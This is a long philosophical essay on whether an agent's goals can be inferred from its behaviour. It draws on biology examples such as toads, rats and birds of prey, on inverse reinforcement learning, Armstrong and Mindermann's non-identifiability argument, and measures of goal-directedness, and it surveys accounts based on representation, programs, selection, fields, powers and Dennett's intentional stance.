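Their answer to an objection by Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy relies on the same assumption. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells. Matthen and Levy argued in 1984 that Nagel would have to call destroying the body the goal of this behaviour. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infections, and that the attack is misdirected because the markers on the body's cells are indistinguishable from those of an infection. Judged by behaviour alone, however,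 "destroy whatever carries these markers" fits both the healthy and the diseased cases, while "destroy infections" fits only the healthy ones. Hill and colleagues' description is surely the natural one, but their reply works only if we already have some reason to count the diseased cases as mistakes.

Behaviour can sometimes provide that reason. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which can take a detour to their prey even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments found that they choose each direction by a simple rule about whether horizontal lines are in view, rather than planning the route. Misleading painted lines would presumably lead them astray. Yet it would be odd to say that their goal is to follow lines, because a spider that reaches its prey stops following lines and attacks. Similarly, a toad that spits out cardboard but swallows worms treats the two differently, even if it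 approaches them alike.

Learning provides stronger evidence. Hill and colleagues stress that animals can acquire markers and that a marker's meaning can change with experience. Monkeys given fruit juice for touching a lever after a light came on began to press the lever as soon as they saw the light. The worm *C. elegans* is attracted to the odour of some harmful bacteria, but hermaphrodites learn to avoid it after experience with the bacteria. The bacteria smell the same as before, so if the odour had been the worms' goal, they should have kept approaching it.

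This is docility in Tolman and Pepper's sense, and it is more useful for telling a goal from its marker than for telling apart outcomes that are lawfully tied. Suppose a toad gives up on cardboard strips after several failures to get anything edible, but goes on snapping at worms. It is docile with respect to food but not to catching moving strips, since every piece of cardboard it caught was a success by that standard. If it also learned to snap at pieces of meat that looked nothing like worms, food would be a better candidate for its goal than worms. When an animal can learn about the difference between a marker and a goal, its goal is underdetermined only by the evidence we have so far.

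Some of the competing outcomes follow one another in time. The toad approaches the worm, catches it, swallows it, absorbs its nutrients and perhaps survives to breed. Okasha says that choosing one effect in such a chain as "the" function of a trait is partly a matter of convention, and that the same is probably true of "the" goal.

Behaviour can partly settle which of several outcomes is a goal, because it can show that an animal pursues one outcome for the sake of another. A rat that has learned that food is in a certain corner will leave the corner if the food moves, but it will still seek the food. It goes to the corner for the sake of the food, and both can be goals without competing. Such dependence is harder to find for more distant outcomes. Hill and colleagues point out that a bird must finish its nest before it gets any feedback about whether chicks will survive in it, so while building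 it can only compare the nest with some standard for nests. If an observer damages the nest and the bird repairs it, a sound nest is plausibly one of its goals, but the repair does not show whether the bird is building for the sake of the chicks. If the bird changed how it built after losing a brood, that would be some evidence that it was. If no bird ever did, the choice between the nest and the chicks would be largely conventional as far as behaviour goes.

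The most difficult case would be a toad that swallowed cardboard as readily as worms and never learned to avoid it. In the garden, its behaviour would fit the goals of catching moving strips, catching worms and getting food equally well. If the laboratory trials counted too, its behaviour would be plastic over a wider range of conditions for catching moving strips than for eating. No further trial would reverse this, so a behaviourist would have to say that the toad's goal was to catch moving strips. Anyone who still thought that it wanted food would have to count only conditions like those in the garden, or appeal to something other than its behaviour.

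## One behaviour, many combinations of goal, belief and ability

A toad that snaps at cardboard may want cardboard, or it may want food and mistake the cardboard for a worm. Ehring's bird of prey nearly always wounds without killing. It may aim to wound and be good at it, or aim to kill and lack the skill. Tugby suggests this could be goal mimicry, since a bird that aimed to kill would always behave as if it aimed to wound.

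A bird can wound its prey without killing it, whereas equal angles and equal arcs always go together. What an animal does depends on its goal, its beliefs about its surroundings and its abilities, so an observer can explain the behaviour by either goal if they adjust the beliefs or abilities they attribute to the bird. A bird that aims to kill will inflict the same wounds as one that aims to wound if it thinks the prey is slightly to the left of where it is, or if it sees the prey correctly but cannot control its talons.

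A bird that stops once it has wounded its prey may still have aimed to kill. It may have taken the motionless prey to be dead, or one attack may have exhausted it. The experimenter can test these explanations by making the prey move or letting the bird rest, but someone determined to keep attributing a favoured goal to the bird can propose another mistaken belief or another weakness.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that, given any two of an agent's behaviour, goal and model of the world, one can work out the third. An observer who has only the behaviour cannot work out the other two, because many combinations of goal and model would produce it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) calls attribution very underdetermined when both the goals and the beliefs are unknown.

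### Policies and rewards

Computer scientists have stated the problem exactly in work on inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to have programs learn what people want by watching them. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that taking a given action in one state leads to another state. A policy gives an action for every state. A reward function *R* gives a number for each step and represents the agent's goal. For a hungry rat, *R* might be 10 for a step that ends in eating and 0 for every other step.

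Later rewards usually count for less. If the discount γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it comes one step later and 8.1 two steps later. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected total.

Anyone who knows an agent's policy and environment knows what the agent would do in every state, including states that never arise, and could work out its variancy for any outcome. In the results that follow, the observer knows both, and so has far more behavioural evidence than anyone has about a real rat.

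Even so, it is too easy to find a reward that fits. If *R* is the same number at every step and the agent can't change how many steps there are, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal even if the agent can end the run early, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that it is therefore always a possible solution. For example, zero reward fits a rat that runs to the food, although an agent with that reward wants nothing.

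Some other changes to the reward also leave the optimal policies alone. Doubling every reward is an obvious example. Ng, Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a less obvious one, called potential shaping. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), and add the following to the reward for a step from *s* to *s'*:

γΦ(*s'*) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose a rat runs from the entrance to a junction and then to the food, where the run ends. With γ at 0.9 and a reward of 10 for eating, the run is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now let Φ be 20 at the junction and 0 everywhere else. The reward for the step to the junction rises from 0 to 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the reward for the step to the food falls from 10 to 10 − 20 = −10. The run is still worth 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9.

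The rat would still go on to the food under the new reward, even though that reward seems to describe a rat that loves the junction and hates eating. Waiting at the junction now gives a reward of −2 a step, which totals −20 if the rat waits for ever, while eating gives only −10. In general, the agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained by arriving there, so the total for every route from a given start changes by the same amount.

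According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves their full ranking. Shaping therefore gives no reason to conclude that the rat might hate food. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences, whose meaning lies in the preferences they express. On this view, the rat's two rewards are two ways of writing the same goal. A constant reward expresses no preference, so it can't be defended as another way of writing that goal.

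Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling may alter the optimal policy. In a single maze, however, many other changes may leave that policy the same. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) warns that a shaped reward that fits one environment can fail when the effects of actions change. For example, an observer might attach the bonus of 18 to turning left at the entrance, because that leads the rat to the junction. If someone then moved the junction to the right, this reward could still favour turning left, away from the food. Using more environments helps here, as it did in separating a place from a turn.

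An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goals than a perfect one. If a rat usually takes the better of two paths but sometimes takes the worse, how often it takes each indicates how strongly it prefers the better one. A rat whose reward was the same everywhere would take each equally often. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for agents whose choices are random in one particular way, behaviour in a fixed environment determines the reward, apart from shaping and changes that almost never matter. But inferring the reward this way requires knowing how the agent's mistakes arise.

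### Always taking the tea

The results so far assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or fails only in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is anything that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases.

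Suppose someone can have tea or coffee every morning and always takes tea. At least four descriptions fit:

| Description | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, prefers tea | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational, prefers coffee | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are |
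| Prefers coffee, but has a fixed habit | 0 | 1 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are |

The last planner would work with any rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises this by showing that, for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward and always output the given policy.

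They assume that the agent always does the same thing in the same state and has finitely many actions, and that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy. They put no restriction on planners. More observation cannot help, since the observer already knows everything the agent would do. If the café moved the tea upstairs and the customer climbed the stairs to get it, each description could still explain the climb. On the anti-rational description, for instance, getting the tea would still be the worst option by the customer's own reward, so the customer would climb the stairs to get it.

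A behaviourist can fairly answer part of this. On all four rows, the customer's behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to tea, so Braithwaite and Nagel could say that tea is the goal. Someone who climbs stairs to get the drink with the lowest score is, for most purposes, trying to get that drink. The two minus signs then look like another odd way of recording the same goal.

The customer with the fixed habit is harder to dismiss, because such people exist. A smoker who has tried for years to quit may buy cigarettes as reliably as a contented smoker, and may walk just as far when the nearest shop is shut. Economists who infer preferences from choices would say that both want to smoke. Armstrong and Mindermann object that failing to reach an achievable goal does not imply wanting to fail. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because the contented smoker would welcome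 a free packet, while the one trying to quit would be better off without it.

### Preferring the simplest description

Scientists often choose between hypotheses that fit the same evidence by preferring the simpler one. It would be natural to reject the odd customers on these grounds. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

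1. A program that produces a planner and a reward can also produce the policy, with a short extra instruction to apply one to the other. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A program that produces the policy can also produce an indifferent agent, with a short extra instruction to ignore all rewards. So the indifferent agent is not much more complex than the policy.
3. The indifferent agent is therefore among the simplest descriptions that fit.

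Suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits and the extra instructions take 20 and 30. Then no pair can take fewer than 980 bits, and the indifferent agent takes at most 1,030. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so an agent with reward −*R* is about as simple as one with reward *R*.

The argument depends on a programming language in which these instructions are short. It also treats small differences in length as unimportant, which is open to question. A common way of turning simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so the possible difference of 50 bits would make one description about 10^15 times more probable than the other. The theorem doesn't determine which description would be more probable.

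In a separate argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it would not be the description we want. A description of a person that most people would find reasonable has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes these choices, but not the judgement that paying extra for chocolate was an error rather than a sign of wanting it more, so a reasonable description must contain extra information. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

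This is fairly persuasive for people but less so for rats. Suppose the shortest program for a rat's policy works out which movements would lead to food and then makes them. A description of the rat as indifferent to food has to include that whole calculation and then add that the rat doesn't care. Such a description seems to treat food as the rat's goal without calling it one. This reply doesn't help with Ehring's bird, though, because working out how to wound and working out how to kill with poor aim are different calculations with the same result.

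Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

### Goals as useful predictions

We can ask which goal best predicts what an agent does, rather than what it secretly wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute a goal when doing so helps us predict behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this into a measure. They define a system as directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its choices well by assuming it is optimising that function. A utility function scores outcomes, much as a reward function scores steps.

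Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese at the left or right end. Utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. To allow for imperfect mice, the hypothesis gives each move a probability proportional to *e* raised to β times the move's utility. β represents the mouse's competence. When β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and when β is large, it nearly always makes the best move.

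Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction sets β to log 2, which gives the two moves weights of 2 and ½, and so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average log probability of the mouse's actual moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting at random would give log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves.

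A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 for getting cheese, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They also offer a version in which anything that does worse than chance gets a negative score.

Neither version of the formula can represent a bird that tries to kill but keeps failing in the same way, because both treat incompetence as random error. Suppose the bird can strike the neck, which kills, or the wing, which wounds, and it strikes the wing 95 per cent of the time. Its score for wounding is about 0.49. Its score for killing is also about 0.49, or −0.49 in the version with signs, which would suggest that it is trying not to kill. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the same weakness in other methods, which draw wrong conclusions when an agent repeats one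 kind of mistake.

The score also depends on how one describes the outcome. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four, and examined agents that behaved optimally for each target. The score for the actual reward fell as the target grew, because more policies did well by it. But when the researchers searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The agents had headed for the nearest target squares, so they seemed strongly directed at those squares alone. A narrow goal can therefore score higher than the broader goal the agent was optimal for. An experimenter could reveal this by blocking the nearest squares, but that evidence would come from a new environment.

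The outcomes that count as possible goals must also be limited. Otherwise, any agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for performing exactly the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the agent's own actions out of the candidate goals. They say that their measure shows how much evidence a chosen set of outcomes provides, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals.

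### The mouse without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse looking for cheese when there is none. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so this measure cannot distinguish the mouse from one that is wandering about. They say this makes the definition too permissive, because anything would count as directed towards whatever it cannot affect.

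That isn't quite right, since every mouse in the empty row scores 0, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that outcomes a system cannot influence always score 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof but reply that 0 is also the highest score available, so all the mice are equally directed towards the cheese. It is more natural to read the scores as providing no evidence about any of the mice. Still, Rajcic and Søgaard have identified a real weakness, which is that the measure conflates having a goal with having a chance of reaching it. A mouse that sniffs at every corner surely differs from one that dozes, and an observer could tell them apart, but both get the same score for cheese.

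They make the same point with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's choices make no difference to the outcome, so they provide no evidence that it wanted to be swallowed. If the model also recorded how soon the mouse fell in, the choices might matter again. Whether the mouse can have this goal therefore depends on how someone sets up the model.

Their objection about the grain of goals is more general. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, to eat it now or to keep it for later, to enjoy the taste or to stop being hungry. Any goal stated as a list of conditions can be made narrower by adding another condition, such as winning a tennis match by a certain margin rather than just winning it. Many of these differences are testable, and Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would run after a replacement piece. But there is always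 another difference to test, and a measure that tends to favour narrow goals does not provide a stopping point.

In another of their examples, two mice compete for one piece of cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The mouse that walks away may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Either way, it wants the cheese, even though it is moving in the wrong direction. To choose between the two explanations, an observer has to know what the mouse can smell and what it expects its rival to do.

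Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score measures only how well a system fits the model used to describe it. Their examples don't establish so strong a conclusion. A measurement that depends on assumptions can still be objective if the assumptions are true and can be checked. For example, we can test whether a mouse can smell cheese from ten squares away. Their conclusion is more convincing where no further fact could decide between two models, as may be true of some of the finer differences between one cheese goal and another.

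### One goal and two models of the world

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a more favourable case, in which the observer already knows the agent's goal. They ask how far the observer could then predict what the agent will do somewhere new. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to serve its goal best, and that it is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where people have observed it.

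Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to make patients healthy. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart directly. Two of the types have high blood pressure. In the observed population, A works for 60 per cent of patients and B for 40 per cent, so the system prefers A. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone the same blood pressure as those two types.

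The observations do not show how the other three types would respond to A or B at the new blood pressure, and the system may have filled this gap in more than one way. On one model of the world that fits all the data, A would now work for 80 per cent and B for 20 per cent. On another, A would work for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent, and a system with that model would switch to B.

The system would still aim at health after the switch, and its unexpected choice would come from a belief that made no difference in the old environment. An observer who saw the switch might wrongly conclude that the system had never aimed at health.

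The old behaviour still provides some information. Before any observation, the advantage the system sees in A could be anything from −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the data narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8, which isn't enough to rule out either treatment. Observing the system in several environments can narrow the range further. But if the system learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how it changed, past behaviour can't rule out any choice.

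If the goal is unknown too, the range is again −1 to 1. A partial assumption about the goal narrows it a little. Suppose the system has its own standard of health, and a patient who is healthy by the doctors' test has at least a 90 per cent chance of being healthy by that standard. The range is then −0.64 to 0.82.

### Assumptions that would settle the goal

To infer a goal from behaviour, an observer has to hold the other contributions fixed. The following assumptions would be enough in many cases:

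- The observer knows what the system is able to do, at least in the conditions of the test.
- The observer knows what the system takes to be the case, or can assume that it is right about familiar surroundings.
- The system tends to choose what it takes to be the better way to its goal, and its mistakes follow a known pattern.
- Its goal does not change between tests, and any change in its beliefs or abilities is one the observer can detect.
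- The candidate goals leave out constant rewards and the system's own movements.

If the tests were varied enough, these assumptions would determine how the system ranks the outcomes that the tests separate, but they would not separate outcomes that always occur together.

Ability is probably the easiest of these to check, because success is less ambiguous than failure. A bird that hits a neck-sized target nine times out of ten can hit such a target, whatever its reason for doing so. If it misses, it may be unable to hit the target or may not be trying. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for AI agents, and describes giving an agent standard capability tests before examining its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard report a similar method from Everitt and colleagues, who first estimate what an agent can do and then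 compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

For the bird, two further experiments would go a long way. One removes the shadows that may be misleading it. The other offers prey so frail that even a glancing blow kills it, after the bird has had time to learn this:

| Explanation of the wounds | Without the shadows | With frail prey |
|---|---|---|
| It aims to wound | Still wounds | Strikes more gently or stays away |
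| It aims to kill, but shadows mislead it | Kills | Attacks as usual |
| It aims to kill, but has poor control of its talons | Still wounds | Attacks as usual |

If the bird went on killing frail prey, someone could still defend the hypothesis that it aims to wound by saying that it had failed to learn how frail the prey was. But this explanation would be hard to believe if the bird had watched twenty animals die from a light blow and learned other things quickly. Independent evidence about beliefs and abilities can therefore limit the trade-off without eliminating it.

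However, no further choice can test the assumption that choices tend to follow preferences, because the anti-rational customer and the one with the fixed habit would do whatever the lover of tea would do. A behaviourist can make the assumption part of what it means to have a goal. This is reasonable for birds and torpedoes, but it implies that no person could reliably act against what they want, even though a smoker who is trying to give up seems to do so every day.

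## What besides behaviour might fix the goal

Most people would say that the smoker who is trying to give up wants something different from the contented one, and would look for the difference in the smokers' minds rather than in what they buy. Philosophers and biologists have proposed several things besides behaviour that might make one outcome the goal: a desire or other inner representation, an inner program, the system's history, a structure around the system, or a basic power directed at the outcome.

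Three earlier cases make good tests: Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, the toad that never learns to avoid cardboard, and the amateur geometer, for whom equal angles and equal arcs always occur together.

### Desires and representations

According to Okasha, Andrew Woodfield thought our core concept of having a goal involves wanting something. This view easily explains the example of the cat, which is waiting for a mouse if it wants one and expects one to come out, even if the hole is empty. The cat can also like cream without waiting for any.

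It is harder to believe that a plant or a thermostat wants anything. Woodfield therefore added a broader concept, covering any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel objected that a tadpole's development into a frog is clearly goal-directed, but the inner state behind it is perhaps some complex part of its genetic material, which does not usefully resemble a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees that growing into a frog is not much like deliberately pursuing a goal, but thinks Woodfield may still be right that biologists who talk about goals are partly treating organisms as if they were people.

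Frederick Adams in 1979 and Roger Faber in 1986 required only that the system contain a representation of the goal. On Adams's view, as Tugby explains it, a feedback system gets its feedback from a representation of the target rather than from the target itself. In a thermostat, the dial's position could be this representation. On this view, a system can have a goal that it never reaches or that does not exist.

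Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. People can read the dial, but that is not enough, because the goal is supposed to belong to the thermostat. Representing something that does not exist also seems to require intentionality, the feature of thoughts that makes them about things. People usually attribute intentionality only to minds. Intentionality may itself be a teleological notion, which would be a problem for anyone trying to define goals in non-teleological terms.

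It is also unclear what the dial represents. The faulty thermostat holds a room at 26 degrees with its dial at 20. The dial seems to represent 20 degrees because someone at the factory chose to print that number there. Without the number, the best reason for matching a dial position with a temperature is that the thermostat brings the room to that temperature. That is a fact about behaviour, and by that standard the dial represents 26 degrees.

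Okasha defends a more cautious version. Representations need not be conscious, and cognitive scientists already attribute unconscious ones to organisms and their parts. An animal might represent its goal internally, compare that goal with its actual state, and act to reduce the difference. Some, but not all, goal-directed animal behaviour works like this. The account would cover the tadpole only if the tadpole's genes represented the adult frog, which is a more controversial idea.

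Representations can distinguish a goal of equal angles from a goal of equal arcs, because a person can think about angles without thinking about arcs. They are less helpful with the toad. A state in its brain responds to small, elongated things that move lengthwise, but it is as hard to tell whether this state represents worms, food or moving strips as it is to tell which of them the toad is pursuing. The representational account needs a theory of what inner states represent, and if that theory relies on the toad's behaviour, the same underdetermination recurs.

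### Programs

Mayr held that an evolved program guides a goal-directed process to an end point, where the process stops. He was thinking mainly of instructions in DNA, but he allowed for "open" programs, which an animal's experience can modify. The program exists before the process begins, so the goal does not have to cause the process from the future. For the same reason, a salmon can be heading for the stream where it hatched even if that stream has dried up.

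Nagel's counterexample, the knee-jerk reflex, suggests that this account counts too many processes as goal-directed. Mayr tried to exclude merely automatic processes, but Nagel argued that doing so consistently would also exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to count as goal-directed. This objection is more serious than Nagel's other complaint, that nobody can inspect the program. Suppes agreed with that complaint in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, but it concerns only how we find out about goals.

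Biology has also become less favourable to Mayr's idea. Okasha points out that the genome reacts to its surroundings and that gene activity often depends on the environment. A program that starts and directs the whole process is therefore at best a metaphor for what genes do.

Computers have programs, so they make it easier to see what a program could settle. Suppose a machine divides an angle into three by trial and error, and is programmed to measure the three smaller angles and start again if they differ. A second machine is programmed to measure the arcs instead. If both measure accurately, they accept and reject the same drawings, so their behaviour could not show which one checks angles, but an engineer could find out by reading the programs. The goal would still be in doubt, because a machine might check angles as a convenient way of getting equal arcs, and the instruction to measure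 angles does not specify what the measuring is for.

### Selection and design

Another approach is to ask how the system came to be as it is. On a historical account, the goal of an animal's behaviour is whatever effect led natural selection to preserve that behaviour, and a machine's goal is what its designer intended.

On this account, the goal of the toad that never learns is food, because its ancestors left more offspring by snapping at small moving things, which were usually food. The toad therefore makes a mistake when it swallows cardboard, even though nothing in its behaviour shows this. The account also supports the view that an immune system attacking the body's own cells is still aiming to destroy infections.

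Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon, which kills innocent people whatever its designer intended, is a strong objection to the view that a designer's intention fixes a machine's goal. Suppose an engineer builds a missile to follow enemy aircraft, but a wiring mistake makes it follow airliners instead. It turns when they turn and compensates for crosswinds. On this view, the missile is still aiming at enemy aircraft and malfunctions every time it hits an airliner. That description is useful to someone investigating the mistake, but it would mislead an airline pilot trying to predict what the missile would do next. Tugby notes that explaining the machine's goal by the designer's intention only explains one teleological notion by another. It leaves open what gives the designer that intention.

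Natural selection has no intentions, so it avoids this last problem. But the effect that selection favoured may not be the animal's own goal. Okasha describes ants infected with the liver fluke, a parasite that has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening an infected ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. Selection on flukes explains the climbing, so a historical account would suggest that the ant climbs in order to be eaten. A defender could answer that this is the fluke's goal and that the ant is only its instrument, but they would then need a way to decide whose behaviour the climbing is.

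Individual animals also pursue outcomes that selection never specifically favoured. No ancestor of the rats in the chocolate milk experiment gained anything by learning to wait at an unmarked spot in a laboratory. A historical theorist could say that the rats inherited a general tendency to seek food and learned the rest. This seems reasonable, but then each rat's own learning explains why it goes to that spot rather than another.

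Selection can distinguish between outcomes that usually occur together if only one of them helped the ancestors. Toads, for example, were nourished by the food they ate, not by the shape of the worms. Selection cannot distinguish between outcomes that always occurred together and made the same difference to survival. It also does not single out one stage of a causal chain as the goal, since swallowing the worm, absorbing its nutrients and living long enough to breed all helped toads to leave offspring.

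### Fields around the system

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, argue that a larger physical structure, which they call a field, surrounds and guides every goal-directed thing. For a torpedo, the field is the sound spreading out from a ship. Because the sound surrounds the torpedo, it can guide the torpedo from many starting points and back on course after a disturbance. A watch that receives signals from a phone can likewise correct itself, but a mechanical watch that runs slow stays slow until someone resets it.

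A field can be inside an organism, because it only has to be external to the thing it guides. In a fruit fly embryo, cells release substances that form gradients across the whole body and help determine where the segments, head and limbs develop. McShea and Babcock can therefore explain why an embryo's development is persistent without having to find anything like a desire in its genes.

They accept that the ball in the bowl is slightly goal-directed, since gravity guides it to the bottom. On their view, the degree of goal-directedness depends on how many levels a system has at which a field guides the things within it, and on how many such arrangements operate side by side. The ball has only one level. A dung beetle has many, including the systems that control its growth, internal chemistry and movements. This ranks the ball low, which Lee and McShea's numerical measures of persistence and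 plasticity did not do, but an observer must look inside the beetle to count its levels.

The theory is more convincing about how a system stays on course than about which outcome is its goal. A dung beetle uses the Milky Way to roll its ball of dung in a straight line away from the dung pile, which makes other beetles less likely to steal it. But the same stars could guide a beetle rolling its ball back to the pile. Likewise, if someone reversed the connections to a torpedo's rudder, the sound of a ship would steer the torpedo away. The goal therefore depends on the system's inner workings as well as on the field.

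McShea and Babcock acknowledge that inner mechanisms matter, and their main aim is to explain how goal-directed behaviour is possible. Their theory does not settle the disputed cases. In one, light reflected from a strip of cardboard guides the toad much as light from a worm does. In another, a drawing with equal angles also has equal arcs, so its light carries information about both.

### Powers directed at an outcome

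Tugby proposes that many goals depend on powers, which are dispositions, such as fragility, understood as real features of things rather than summaries of what the things would do. One reason for taking this view is the trouble that finks and antidotes caused for definitions of dispositions. Tugby adapts Kroll's 2017 account, on which having a power just is being in a state directed at an end. When something activates the power, either the end comes about at once or a process begins that would reach it if nothing interrupted. Even an electron has powers in this sense, but a power counts as goal-directed only when it belongs to a sufficiently complex system and is plastic and persistent.

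The account allows for failure because a power can exist without ever producing its result. Tugby says a bird that regularly fails to kill can still have the power to kill if it has, for example, the right anatomy and psychology.

But the bird also has the power to wound, which it uses all the time. According to Tugby, the goal is whatever the system's characteristic powers are directed at, so we need to know which of its powers are characteristic. He considers a similar problem about a doctor who seems to have the power both to heal people and to murder them. He replies that a benevolent doctor does not have an immediate power to murder, although she could acquire one by changing radically. This is plausible, but it relies on the doctor's desires to determine which power she has.

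Another difficulty is that if the cat's crouching is a process directed at catching a mouse, it should end in a catch if nothing interrupts it. Yet the cat could crouch at the empty mousehole for a week without catching anything. A defender could count the lack of a mouse as an interruption, but then the lack of a bowl of cream might count as one too. Woodfield's proviso had the same problem when absences counted as obstacles.

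David Armstrong objected that if a power never produces its result, it points to something that does not exist. Tugby answers that a power points to a type of outcome rather than a particular event. Salt that never gets wet can still be soluble because its power points to dissolving in general. Tugby thinks such types exist even if they have no instances, so his answer requires believing in abstract objects that many philosophers reject.

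Types can be fine-grained enough to distinguish equal angles from equal arcs, so a power could be directed at one without being directed at the other. But anything that can produce equal angles can also produce equal arcs, and the account does not explain why only one of these should be the goal. If being directed at an end is a basic fact, there may be no explanation to find. Tugby reports that some critics find this basic notion of directedness no clearer than the idea of a disposition, which it was meant to explain.

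### What plasticity and persistence still show

These accounts would lead an observer to look in different places when behaviour leaves the goal open:

| What fixes the goal | Where to look besides behaviour |
|---|---|
| A desire or representation | The brain or control mechanism |
| A program | The genes or the computer code |
| Selection or design | The ancestors' environment or the designer's plans |
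| A field | The sound, light or chemicals that guide the system |
| A basic power | The structure that gives the system its abilities |

Someone who thinks that something besides behaviour fixes the goal can still treat plasticity and persistence as evidence of it. An animal that represents food as its goal will probably take different routes to it and get round obstacles. Tugby says explicitly that patterns of behaviour may be evidence of a power's goal without constituting it. He still uses plasticity and persistence to distinguish goal-directed powers from simpler ones, but takes them to describe what a power is for and how it could show itself, rather than its past successes.

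Mayr and the defenders of representation can separate a goal more completely from the behavioural evidence for it. One reason to do so, which Okasha gives, is that people often lose interest in a goal after pursuing it briefly, or give up after one failure. Someone who tries a locked door once and walks away was trying to open it, but barely persisted. A historical theorist can similarly say that an injured toad still has the inherited goal of catching food even though it can no longer catch any.

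McShea and Babcock remain closer to Braithwaite and Nagel. They apply their theory to all persistent and plastic systems, including a hurricane that restores itself after disturbances. They use the field to explain why a system behaves this way, but they don't require a desire or a history of selection to call it goal-directed.

### Goals as the best interpretation

Daniel Dennett holds that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On this view, there need not be a hidden fact that makes one outcome the goal. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, summarise his three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the facts of physics, the design stance uses what the system's parts are for, and the intentional stance treats the system as having beliefs and goals. Okasha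 adds that Dennett saw no sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one did.

On this view, the cat is after a mouse if that interpretation predicts its behaviour best. The tests with a second mousehole and with frail prey could therefore favour one interpretation of the cat and one of the bird. Dennett's method can use everything a system does, including what people say. A smoker who asks for help giving up is easier to understand as someone who wants to stop.

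Two interpretations may still predict behaviour equally well. If no test could separate them, no further fact would make one right and the other wrong. This is easy to accept for a cat that hunts mice and voles alike, or for a rat whose choices never depend on the difference between two outcomes that a law of nature ties together. With a person, such as the amateur, remarks about angles may break the tie, because the best interpretation of a person also has to make sense of what they say.

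Critics may object that the toad's brain or history might support food as the goal even when its behaviour does not. A follower of Dennett could include those facts if they improved predictions. If they changed no prediction about the toad, "food" and "moving strips" would be equally good descriptions of its goal.

The best interpretation can also depend on the question being asked. Bourrat and Barron say that a cheetah's goal can equally well be to catch prey or to produce offspring, depending on the timescale. Someone predicting the cheetah's next turn needs the goal of catching prey, while someone studying its whole life may be more interested in the goal of producing offspring. The two answers are compatible, so this indeterminacy is milder than a tie between rival goals.

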